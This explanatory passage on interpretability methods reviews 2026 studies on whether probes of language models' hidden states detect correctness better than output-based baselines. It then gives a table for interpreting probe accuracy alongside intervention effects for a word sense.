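A probe sometimes gives the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, and researchers have taken this as a sign of hidden knowledge. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using factual questions. They used fifty labelled questions to find the average difference between the vectors for right and wrong answers, then chose the answer whose vector lay farthest in that direction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that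 invite common misconceptions, this method was right 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

That comparison favours the vectors, because the researchers fitted the direction to labelled examples from the same kind of test and did not fit the probabilities to anything. Directions from other question sets also failed to transfer to TruthfulQA, so the method may have picked up features of how its true answers are written. In October 2026 the paper took a new title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. ("Hidden states" is another name for a model's internal vectors.)

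Other recent studies with stronger baselines also find small gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal vectors to information from the output improved the detection of wrong answers by 0.002 to 0.004 on one task and 0.03 to 0.06 on another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), internal vectors improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about three percentage points, which was within the variation between test sets. They helped more in predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. The paper's explanation is that the model makes this decision, whereas correctness depends on the outside world.

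*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a classifier using only ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes of internal vectors. But a probe did better than the model's own preference between answers on a task where the wording didn't reveal the correct answer. The model had to judge a claim about where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. For short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's preference 0.59. For long paths, which the model couldn't follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54.

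These studies are about facts and reasoning. Word senses differ because the surrounding text usually determines them, but the same comparison is still useful for "bark". A researcher who thinks a model represents a sense that it fails to report should compare the probe with a text-only classifier and with the model's relative probabilities for the two senses, adjusted on the same labelled examples.

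### Combining a probe with an intervention

For one word at one layer, the table gives the conclusion that each combination of results supports. "High" means clearly above the baselines on new documents, and an effect counts only if it is clearly larger than the effect of a random or same-sense change.

| Probe accuracy | Effect on predictions | What the results warrant |
|---|---|---|
| High | Present | The sense is decodable, and the model uses either the sense or something closely correlated with it. Passages that separate the two are needed to tell which. |
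| High | Absent | The sense is decodable, but there is no evidence that the model uses it at this point. It may use it in another layer, at another word or for another task. |
| Low | Present | The changed vector matters to the output. The sense may be in a form that this classifier cannot read, or the change may have affected something else, such as grammar. |
| Low | Absent | There is no evidence that the sense is decodable or that the model uses it here. Another classifier, layer or word position could still give a different result. |
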